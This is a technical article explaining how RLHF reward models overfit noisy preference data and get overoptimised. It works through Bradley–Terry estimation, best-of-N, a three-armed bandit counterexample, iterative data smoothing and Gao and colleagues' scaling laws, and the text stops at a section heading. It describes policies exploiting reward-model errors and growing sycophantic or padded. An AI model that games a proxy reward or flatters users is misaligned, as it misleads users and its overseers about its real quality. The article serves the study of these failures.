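# Overoptimisation and overfitting in reward models learned from noisy preference data

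## Preference data, reward models and the two failures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a developer uses the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. The score is a proxy for the quality people want, which nobody can write down as a formula. Training on this proxy can go wrong in two ways. The reward model can fit accidental patterns in its data, which is called overfitting. The language model's scores can also keep rising while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

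*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of this procedure that produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The fine-tuned model served as the *reference policy*, where "policy" means a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO to tune the reference policy to score well on the reward model.

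### From comparisons to a reward model

Each item of preference data records which of two responses to a prompt a judge picked after reading both. For example, the prompt might be "Why does ice float on water?" Response A explains in two sentences that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense. Response B is longer, sounds more confident, and is wrong. A dataset holds M such comparisons across many prompts.

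Judges do not always pick the better response. The usual assumption about how often they do is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a true reward r\*(x, y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r\*(x, A) − r\*(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one response to the other. If A has a true reward of 1 and B has a true reward of 0, about 27 judges in 100 will choose the wrong answer about ice, which is ordinary behaviour under the model.

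Nobody observes r\*. The developer has only the picks, and looks for a function r̂, the proxy reward, that makes those picks as likely as possible. For one comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, the *cross-entropy loss* is

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)),

and the function that minimises the average of this over all M comparisons is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE. Suppose ten judges compare the two answers about ice and seven choose A. The loss is then smallest when A leads B by log(7/3), about 0.85, a little under the true lead of 1. Six votes for A would have given 0.41 and eight would have given 1.39, so a single vote either way moves the estimate a good deal.

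In practice r̂ is a neural network. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard construction, in which a small output layer attached to a language model returns a single number. All prompts share the same network, so a comparison of two answers about ice also shifts the scores of answers about steam. Without this sharing, preference learning would require impractically many comparisons, but sharing also lets a mistake learned on one prompt affect others.

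The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the scores of both A and B changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, so no number of comparisons can determine the level of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result: two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. A score of 4.2 means nothing by itself, and scores for responses to different prompts, such as an answer about ice and a poem, can't be meaningfully compared. The data do constrain the scale of the reward, because doubling a lead of 1 raises the predicted probability from 73%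 to 88%, and the observed preferences can contradict that prediction.

### Optimising against the reward model

A developer who simply maximised r̂ would get whichever response the reward model happens to score highest, however odd. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E[r̂(x, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over responses from the policy π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A larger regularisation parameter η weakens the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Notation varies widely between papers, and Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, write β for what is here 1/η.

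The objective has an exact solution,

π_η(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(η r̂(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. To see why, substitute π_η back into the objective. It becomes (1/η) log Z(x) minus (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_η); the first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_η. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score. The formula also shows why the level of the reward is harmless: a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels against Z(x).

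Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, and r̂ puts A ahead by 0.85. At η = 1 the optimised policy gives A 70% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.08 nats. At η = 5 it gives A 98.6% of the time, and the divergence is 0.62 nats. But in about three of every hundred groups of ten judges, chance alone produces a majority for B, and exponential weighting amplifies that mistaken lead in the same way. If the majority is six to four, the optimised policy at η = 5 gives A, the correct answer, only 12% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference policy.

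A simpler way to use a reward model leaves the language model's parameters alone. In *best-of-N* sampling, the developer draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This too defines a new policy, and raising N, like raising η, presses harder on the proxy. The customary figure for its distance from the reference policy is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which comes to 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. The formula follows from ranking. Let U be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of that response by N·U^(N−1), and the average of log U over the winners is −1/N, so the average log ratio is log N − (N − 1)/N.

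That argument assumes that no response comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is improbable and N is not too large, conditions that tend to hold for long free-form answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

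### Overfitting and overoptimisation

*Overfitting* concerns the reward model alone. Training loss keeps falling while loss on held-out comparisons starts to rise. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight separate updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together stopped the overfitting and much improved the held-out loss. Reward models are still prone to the problem, and Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for one pass over the data.

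*Overoptimisation* occurs when training a policy against a reward model keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the true reward typically rises and then declines. They present overoptimisation as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and repeated rare tokens that score highly because of a quirk of training.

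A developer can catch overfitting by computing the loss on held-out comparisons. A reward model that passes this check can still be overoptimised, because held-out comparisons normally involve the same kinds of response as the training data, and optimisation changes which responses the policy gives. Suppose one in a thousand responses from the reference policy is of a type that r̂ wrongly scores far above all others. Such a response appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so misjudging every one of those pairs lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-10 sampling would pick the overrated type 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would pick it 63% of the time.

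Overfitting can cause such errors in a reward model, but they can also occur without it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace both failures to rarely compared responses, though their argument is about one kind of dataset. Detecting overoptimisation requires some access to the true reward on the *optimised* policy's responses, either from new human judgements or from an artificial judge whose preferences the experimenter knows.

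Held-out accuracy can also be a poor predictor of policy quality for a reason unrelated to overoptimisation. In one experiment, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) took a reward that ranked every pair correctly and reduced the differences between its scores. The resulting reward trained worse policies than less accurate reward models did, because the small differences gave a weak training signal.

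### Prompts as contexts, responses as arms

Much of the theory of these failures comes from the study of bandit problems. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that the name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and must decide each time which arm to pull. Pulling the arm that has paid best so far is *exploitation*, and trying another in case it pays better is *exploration*. In a contextual bandit, the gambler sees some information, the context, before each pull, and the best arm may depend on it.

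In a bandit problem for a language model, the prompt is the context and each possible response is an arm. Exploitation means giving the response with the highest estimated reward, while exploration means giving responses whose reward is still uncertain and asking judges about them. When the feedback is a comparison of two arms instead of a numerical reward, researchers call the problem a duelling bandit.

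The bandit analogy fits single-turn training closely. Ouyang and colleagues called their set-up a bandit environment, which presents a prompt, takes a response, returns one reward and ends the episode. The response does not affect which prompt comes next, so there are no later consequences to plan for, and the thousands of tokens in a response can count as one action. The analogy fails for a long conversation, because an early reply changes what the user says afterwards, although choosing one reply to a fixed conversation history is still a bandit problem. The analogy is looser for the number of arms, because a gambler can try every machine but a developer cannot try every response. Theorems for language models therefore need an assumption about what the reward for one response implies about the reward for another.

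*Regret* is the reward lost relative to the best policy. Over T rounds, with prompt x_t and response y_t in round t, it is

Regret(T) = Σ_t [max_y r\*(x_t, y) − r\*(x_t, y_t)].

This sum suits a system that must perform well while it learns. A developer who collects data, trains once and releases the result cares about the loss of the final policy, and many theorems bound that loss instead.

Regret can be measured with or without the KL penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) include it in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They compare the learned policy with π\*, the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(η r\*), and measure the shortfall in the regularised objective, computed with the true reward. The two measures can differ greatly. In the ice example at η = 1, the policy that answers correctly 70% of the time has a regret of 0.30 against always giving A. Its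 regularised regret against π\*, which gives A only 73% of the time, is 0.002. A small bound on regularised regret means that the policy does well given the chosen penalty for departing from the reference policy, but it can still give many wrong answers.

### Three sources of error

A proxy reward can differ from the true reward because the labels are too few, randomly wrong, or systematically wrong. These three causes need different remedies, and later evidence bears on each separately.

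The ten judges above gave *too few labels*. Each judge chose in line with the Bradley–Terry model, but the estimate was still off. More comparisons shrink this error, provided they involve the responses in question. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data one gathers. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model puts all the aleatoric uncertainty in the labels. The reward is a fixed number in this model, so any remaining doubt about it is epistemic.

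*Random label noise* includes both the disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for and any additional carelessness. If judges click at random on one comparison in five, the share preferring A falls from 73% to 68%, and with unlimited data the fitted lead settles at 0.78 instead of 1. A still ranks higher, but each label is less informative, so a developer needs more of them for the same precision.

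*Systematically wrong labels* err in one direction. Suppose the judges are short of time and overrate response B by 1.5 because of its assured tone. They now choose it 62% of the time. More data will only bring r̂ closer to a lead of 0.5 for the wrong answer, and at η = 5 the optimised policy gives that answer 92% of the time. Held-out comparisons do not reveal the error, because the same judges labelled them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, also distinguish random errors from shared ones. Independent variations in a rater's state around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions cause such a shift and propose a way to test this, but they report no measurements yet.

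*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates both kinds of error on graded labels. It treats random replacement as the harsher test because a random label carries no information about the true preference, while a label shifted by one grade still roughly indicates the preference's strength. This is reasonable for individual labels, but less so for a large dataset that a developer means to optimise against, because random errors mostly cancel out across many labels and a shared bias towards one type of response does not.

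Sycophancy, or agreement with a user's mistaken belief, is the most thoroughly analysed example of such a bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that when optimisation is weak (small η), the change in how often a policy agrees is approximately η times the covariance, under the reference policy, between agreeing and the learned reward. Weak optimisation therefore makes the model more sycophantic if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. This effect nearly vanishes on prompts where the reference policy almost always agrees or almost always corrects, because there is little variation for the reward to act on. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if agreeing responses don't score higher on average.

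A reward model can have a stronger bias than the judges whose preferences it was trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared trained preference models with human majorities on superficial features of responses and found that the models and the majorities disagreed in 39.4% of evaluations. The features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Slight regularities in the training data had become strong ones in the fitted reward, so a reward model can favour padding even when its judges dislike it on the whole.

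## A three-option example in which both failures appear

A reward model can fail in both ways when its only defect is a shortage of labels. Zhu and colleagues show this with a bandit problem small enough to solve by hand. It has one prompt and three possible responses, or arms. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with no bias or careless clicks. They compare arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times and arm 1 with arm 3 once.

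A thousand comparisons are enough to estimate arm 1's lead over arm 2 accurately. Arm 1 wins about 731 of them, and the MLE of its lead is close to the true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. Both failures come from the single comparison with arm 3, which arm 3 wins with probability 0.27.

### How one comparison produces an infinite score

Suppose arm 3 wins. Its score appears in only one term of the training loss, −log σ(r̂(3) − r̂(1)). This term is 0.31 when arm 3 leads by 1, 0.007 when it leads by 5, and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. The term never reaches zero, so a larger lead always fits the data a little better, and the MLE places arm 3 infinitely far above arm 1.

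If arm 1 wins instead, arm 3's score goes to minus infinity by the same reasoning, so neither outcome of a single comparison can give arm 3 a finite score. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, a unique, finite MLE exists only if every arm can be reached from every other arm by following the arrows. Arm 3 has just one arrow, pointing either in or out, so the condition fails no matter how much data there is on arms 1 and 2.

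The infinite score is a case of overfitting, because the fitted reward does very badly on fresh comparisons of arms 1 and 3. Arm 1 wins 73% of those. If the fitted reward puts arm 3 ahead by 10, its average loss on them is 7.3 nats, compared with 0.58 for the true reward. As the lead grows, this loss keeps growing while the training loss shrinks towards zero. Overfitting occurs even when arm 1 wins the single training comparison, because arm 3 would win 27% of fresh ones.

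An error this rare barely changes held-out loss. On a held-out set with the same mix of comparisons, a lead of 10 adds only 0.007 nats to the average loss. The lead grows slowly because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. It tends to infinity as training continues, but stays finite in any actual run.

A developer who releases the highest-scoring response releases arm 3 if it scores even slightly higher than arm 1, and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1. If arm 3's lead is infinite, the KL penalty doesn't help, because exponential weighting gives arm 3 all the probability for any η above zero.

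If arm 3's lead over arm 1 in the learned scores is finite, true reward can rise before it falls as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose training stops when the scores are 1, 0 and 1.2, and the reference policy chooses each arm a third of the time. The average true reward is then the probability of arm 1, which rises from 0.33 to 0.39 at η = 1.5, then drops to 0.27 at η = 5 and 0.02 at η = 20. The average proxy reward rises throughout. True reward rises at first because weak optimisation mostly takes probability away from arm 2, whose low score is correct, but it falls later because strong optimisation moves probability from arm 1 to arm 3.

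### The theorem behind the example

Zhu and colleagues extend the example to datasets of any fixed size M above 500. Each comparison involves arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/M, and arms 1 and 2 otherwise. They prove that, with probability at least 0.09, the loss of the MLE on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount. It follows that, with the same probability, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring arm loses one unit of reward, the maximum possible in this problem.

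The figure of 0.09 comes from two factors. The chance that the dataset contains exactly one comparison of arms 1 and 3 is

M · (1/M) · (1 − 1/M)^(M−1) = (1 − 1/M)^(M−1),

which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as M grows. Arm 3 wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and the product is 0.099. Zhu and colleagues round both factors down.

Their count is conservative because arm 3 also gets an infinite score if it appears two or more times and always wins, which raises the chance of picking the wrong arm to about 0.11. For overfitting alone, losing every comparison is just as bad, and the probability that arm 3 appears and either always wins or always loses is about 0.51. In another 37% of datasets, arm 3 never appears. Only about one dataset in eight contains both a win and a loss for arm 3, and so gives it a finite score.

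This does not contradict the standard result that the MLE converges to the true reward as data accumulate, because that result holds the frequency of each comparison fixed, whereas here arm 3 becomes rarer as the dataset grows. This is a fair description of preference data for language models, where a larger dataset mostly adds new prompts and responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) observes that practical datasets often hold one label, or at most a few, for each pair of responses, so the example's single comparison is more typical than its pair with a thousand labels.

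Adding more arms makes failure more likely. If ten arms are each as rare and as worthless as arm 3, the chance that at least one of them wins its only comparison is about 65%, and with 50 such arms it exceeds 99%. A single such win is enough to make optimisation fail. The analogy with neural reward models is limited because each arm in the example has its own score. A neural reward model's shared parameters can either correct a lucky win or spread its effect, and the example doesn't show which would happen.

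The failure also occurs with finite scores, although infinite scores make the proof short. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, constructed a three-armed problem where the true rewards and the policy's parameters all lie between 0 and 1. They studied direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and several related methods. With probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), the same 0.099 as above, these methods lose more than 0.15 of reward because a poor arm wins a single comparison by luck.

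Rashidinejad and Tian also proved a result for the opposite case, where the rarely compared arm is the good one and the initial policy already favours it, but it loses by chance. Training then makes an optimal policy worse by more than 0.1, again with probability at least 0.099. A remedy that only penalises rarely compared arms does not help here, because the harm comes from undervaluing such an arm.

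### Why stopping early helps

The example suggests a reason why training for a single pass over the data works. Start with all scores equal. The model then predicts 50% for every comparison, so each one pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount. After one gradient step of size α, the score of arm a is

r̂(a) = (α / 2M) · (wins of a − losses of a).

Zhu and colleagues' printed formula omits the factor 1/(2M), which does not affect the ranking. If arm 3 wins its only comparison, arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, for a net of +461. Arm 2 nets −462 and arm 3 nets +1. Arm 1 ranks first by a wide margin, despite losing to arm 3.

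With α = 1 and all 1,001 comparisons used in every step, arm 1's lead over arm 2 comes within 5% of its true value after about six steps, but arm 3 does not overtake arm 1 until roughly step 600. A developer could stop almost anywhere in between and have good scores for arms 1 and 2 without choosing arm 3.

Net wins are nevertheless a crude measure of quality, because they depend on both how good a response is and how often judges saw it. A response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons has +200, while one that wins all 50 of its comparisons has only +50. Early stopping leaves rarely compared arms near their starting score, which penalises them relative to frequent winners but favours them relative to frequent losers. This is more exact than Zhu and colleagues' description of early stopping as a penalty on rarely compared arms. If arm 3 had lost its comparison, it would still rank far above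 arm 2, at −1 against about −460, on much weaker evidence.

A single step also leaves the well-compared pair unfinished. With α = 1, arm 1 leads arm 2 by only 0.46 after one step.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues propose a method, iterative data smoothing (IDS), that is meant to allow longer training without this sensitivity to lone comparisons. Write y_i for the label of comparison i between responses a and b, with y_i = 1 if a won and y_i = 0 if b won. Ordinary training keeps these labels fixed. IDS alternates between changing the reward model to fit the labels and changing the labels to fit the reward model:

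1. Start from the observed labels and an initial reward model with parameters θ.
2. Update the model on the current labels by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss L: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ).
3. Move every label part of the way to the model's current prediction: y_i ← (1 − β) y_i + β σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewards stop changing.

The two step sizes, α and β, are meant to separate common pairs from rare ones. If a dataset contains m comparisons of a pair, the data change the difference between the pair's scores at a rate proportional to αm/M. The labels change at rate β, regardless of m. The developer chooses a β that is well below αm/M for common pairs and well above it for rare ones. A common pair's scores then fit the data before its labels change much, whereas a rare pair's labels reach the model's own prediction before its scores change much. After that, the rare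 comparison no longer changes the scores.

With IDS, arm 1's score in the three-armed example settles near +0.5 and arm 2's near −0.5. The label recording arm 3's win falls from 1 to just under 0.4, and arm 3's score stays close to its starting value of 0, so arm 1 remains the top choice. The result resembles pessimism, but IDS keeps the uncertain score near its starting value instead of lowering it.

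### Where the updates come to rest

To analyse the method, Zhu and colleagues replace the repeated updates for a single pair with differential equations. Let d be the lead of a over b, and let μ be the share of their m comparisons that a won. The equations simplify to

d′ = αm · [μy + (1 − μ)(1 − y) − σ(d)]
y′ = β · [σ(d) − y],

starting from d = 0 and y = 1. (Here α absorbs the division by M.) If training runs for a time T with βT much less than 1 and αmT much greater than 1, the learned probability σ(d) ends close to μ. In other words, training has lasted long enough for the scores to fit the pair, but not long enough for the labels to change.

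Zhu and colleagues also prove that these equations have a single resting point, at d = 0 and y = 1/2. Given unlimited time, every pair ends in a tie, however many comparisons support a difference. Taken at face value, this means the method works only if the developer stops in time, because step 4 of the procedure, which continues until the rewards converge, would erase what the model had learned.

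The equations depart from the algorithm in one respect, however, and it changes this conclusion. They describe each pair with one shared y, and the comparisons that a lost get the label 1 − y, which drifts towards 1 − σ(d). The algorithm keeps a separate label for each comparison and moves all of them towards σ(d). If ȳ is the average label for the pair, the equations become

d′ = αm · [ȳ − σ(d)]
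ȳ′ = β · [σ(d) − ȳ].

These come to rest wherever ȳ equals σ(d), so a tie is only one of many possible endpoints. Because d/(αm) + ȳ/β stays constant over time, the final lead must satisfy

d = (αm/β) · [μ − σ(d)].

σ(d) ends near μ when the ratio αm/β is large, and d ends near zero when the ratio is small. Suppose the ratio is 20 for a pair with 60 comparisons, and therefore 1/3 for a pair with one. If the pair with 60 comparisons has μ = 0.73, it settles at a lead of 0.80, somewhat below the true lead of 1. The pair with one comparison settles at a lead of 0.15 for the winner instead of infinity. The ratio of the step sizes therefore matters more than the stopping time for the algorithm as printed. The shared-label equations agree when μ = 1, as it is for every pair with a single label, recorded from the winner's side.

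Zhu and colleagues regarded the collapse to ties as a defect of the theory and tried a second version of IDS. This version keeps the labels unchanged and multiplies the loss on each comparison by a confidence weight, which falls to zero when the model predicts a tie. The true rewards are a fixed point of training under this version. In preliminary experiments it performed worse than the original and still overfitted, so they kept the original.

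### Simulations and neural-network tests

Zhu and colleagues simulated versions of the hard example with 10 and 20 arms, drawing 60 comparisons and setting α to 0.01 and β to 0.001. They compared IDS with ordinary MLE and with pessimistic MLE, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score. Both kinds of MLE overfitted, while IDS's loss, measured against the true comparison probabilities, fell and then levelled off. As the KL penalty weakened, the IDS policy approached the best possible reward, while the two MLE policies overoptimised.

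They suggest that pessimistic MLE failed because the rewards were unbounded. This fits the worked example, since subtracting a finite margin from an infinite score leaves it infinite. The result is therefore weak evidence about how pessimism performs when rewards are bounded, as its guarantees assume.

The simulation has two limitations. The loss is averaged over all pairs of arms, and if each pair counts equally, errors on rare pairs affect it far more than they would affect the loss on ordinary held-out data. The simulation also used only one random seed. Zhu and colleagues explain that the curve of reward against KL depends heavily on which comparisons are drawn. A single draw therefore shows that IDS can succeed where the MLE fails, but not how often it does.

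The neural-network tests are closer to practice. Zhu and colleagues took pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and discarded the human labels. A *gold reward model*, a fixed model with 6 billion parameters, stood in for the human judge so that the true reward was known. They sampled new labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a 125-million-parameter language model against each one.

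With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, but with IDS it kept falling until it converged. When policies were trained against the ordinary reward models, the gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, while it kept rising for policies trained against the IDS models.

This comparison used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss for both methods, so ordinary training already had the benefit of early stopping. Early stopping is enough to avoid the bad arm in the three-armed example, but it was not enough in this experiment. Either IDS did something that early stopping can't, or the neural reward models had kinds of errors that the example does not contain.

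Results on a second dataset, of summaries of Reddit posts, support the same conclusion. Test accuracy hardly declined under ordinary training, and the two methods differed little in loss or accuracy. The resulting policies still differed significantly in gold reward.

In IDS with β = 0.7, the value used in all the neural-network experiments, an original label keeps 30% of its weight after one update, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. The model is soon training almost entirely on its own earlier predictions, and a bad set of labels can make it worse. Zhu and colleagues found it useful to restore the best checkpoint, chosen on a separate validation set, at the end of every epoch. The gains they report are therefore for smoothing and checkpoint selection combined.

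### Later tests of softened labels

Later work has tested label softening in general more than IDS itself. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that when a reward model trained on the comparisons with the strongest preferences, its training loss quickly collapsed to zero and it learned surface patterns. Soft labels prevented the collapse and significantly improved performance. *GRAM* (2025) found label smoothing critical for its reward models, although earlier experience had suggested that it does little for language models.

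Label smoothing in its usual form replaces every label of 1 with the same slightly lower number. In the three-armed problem, if the recorded win for arm 3 becomes 0.9, the best-fitting lead drops from infinity to log 9, or about 2.2, but arm 3 still ranks first. To change the ranking, a method has to soften the lone label more than the thousand others, as IDS does.

Rashidinejad and Tian developed the closest successor to IDS and criticise IDS directly. They point out that it does not guarantee that the policy stays near the initial model on rare pairs, which matters when that model already has good preferences among responses. Their *dynamic labels* move towards the value that would make the gradient zero, so the policy keeps its original preference on rare pairs and still follows the data on common ones. In four set-ups with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, adding dynamic labels to their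 own training method raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points. They did not compare their method with IDS.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also leaves out IDS, although it compares 14 existing methods for handling noise on three preference datasets with randomly flipped labels. The direct evidence for IDS therefore still comes from the original experiments.

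### Variance without bias

In their January 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues say the root cause of overfitting and overoptimisation is that cross-entropy loss is inadequate when some responses appear much less often than others. In the abstract of the version published at ICML that year, they refer only to "potential reasons". The more cautious wording is justified, because the example proves that rare comparisons are sufficient to cause both failures but does not show how much of the overoptimisation in a real system they explain.

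The main omission in the preprint's analysis is bias. Zhu and colleagues attribute both failures to the variance of preference data, but acknowledge in their conclusion that bias may also contribute. Their neural-network tests leave out bias too, because every label came from the gold reward model with purely random noise.

IDS would do little to correct bias. Suppose the judges overrate arm 3, as the hurried judges overrated the wrong answer about ice, and compare it with arm 1 a thousand times, so that no comparison is rare. IDS relies more on the labels for a pair the more often judges have compared it, so it would preserve most of arm 3's false lead.

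## Experiments that replace the human judge with a known reward

Measuring overoptimisation with human judgements is expensive because the effects can be small, so each point on a curve needs many labels. In October 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. This model supplied the preference labels and also scored the finished policy. Zhu and colleagues later adopted the same design for their neural-network tests.

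### One reward model judges another

Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human rankings for InstructGPT. The gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring response always counted as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model was larger than every proxy, much as human preferences are more complicated than any reward model fitted to them.

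One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 responses, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a sentence about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was 0.95, for a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores vary this erratically on a single prompt, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

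### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The score rose, levelled off and fell, and two formulas described the curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward over the reference policy. Roughly, α measures the initial gain from optimisation, and β (unrelated to the label step size in IDS) measures how quickly the returns diminish. Both depend on the reward model and its data, and their values differ between the two methods.

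Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of peak scores gives α/2β, which is the peak's position, not its height.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β · e^(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL.

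Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N law when they had data only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the new points followed the law. This was a demanding test because many formulas would fit the nearly flat part of the curve but miss the later fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.00 near N = 150 and is still 0.95 at N = 1,000, but it drops to 0.66 at N = 60,000.

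The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker. It also extrapolated well from low to high KL, but Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing the high-KL data. The law can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They found no satisfactory law for the proxy score, which grows roughly in proportion to d.

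### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results under both methods. For best-of-N, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for all sizes and only β fell. Because β appears inside an exponent, a small decrease in β has a large effect on the peak. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to one third moves the peak from 20 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.5.

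Data had a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted held-out labels little better than chance. Beyond that point more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, though α and β followed no simple rule in M. (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one for the height of the peak.)

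A small dataset also means fewer training steps, but Gao and colleagues found that their reward models were limited by too few distinct comparisons, not too few steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for pure guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and the true reward after optimisation did not change. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, gave 0.655 and a substantially higher true reward.

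The four passes did no harm either, whereas Zhu and colleagues saw test loss rise after one or two. This may be because Gao and colleagues always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, while Zhu and colleagues sampled labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities. But a reward model this close to chance has learned little, so the test is poor evidence about overfitting on larger datasets.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward.

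Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which is standard practice. Under PPO, it raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given KL, but not its true reward. The penalty only made the policy stop changing sooner, as ending training early would have done. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels. A strong penalty (η = 5) prevented overoptimisation in their experiment, but it also significantly lowered the true reward.

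KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gain, and more before the true reward began to fall. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although true reward peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

### Independent noise shrinks the gain but does not reverse it

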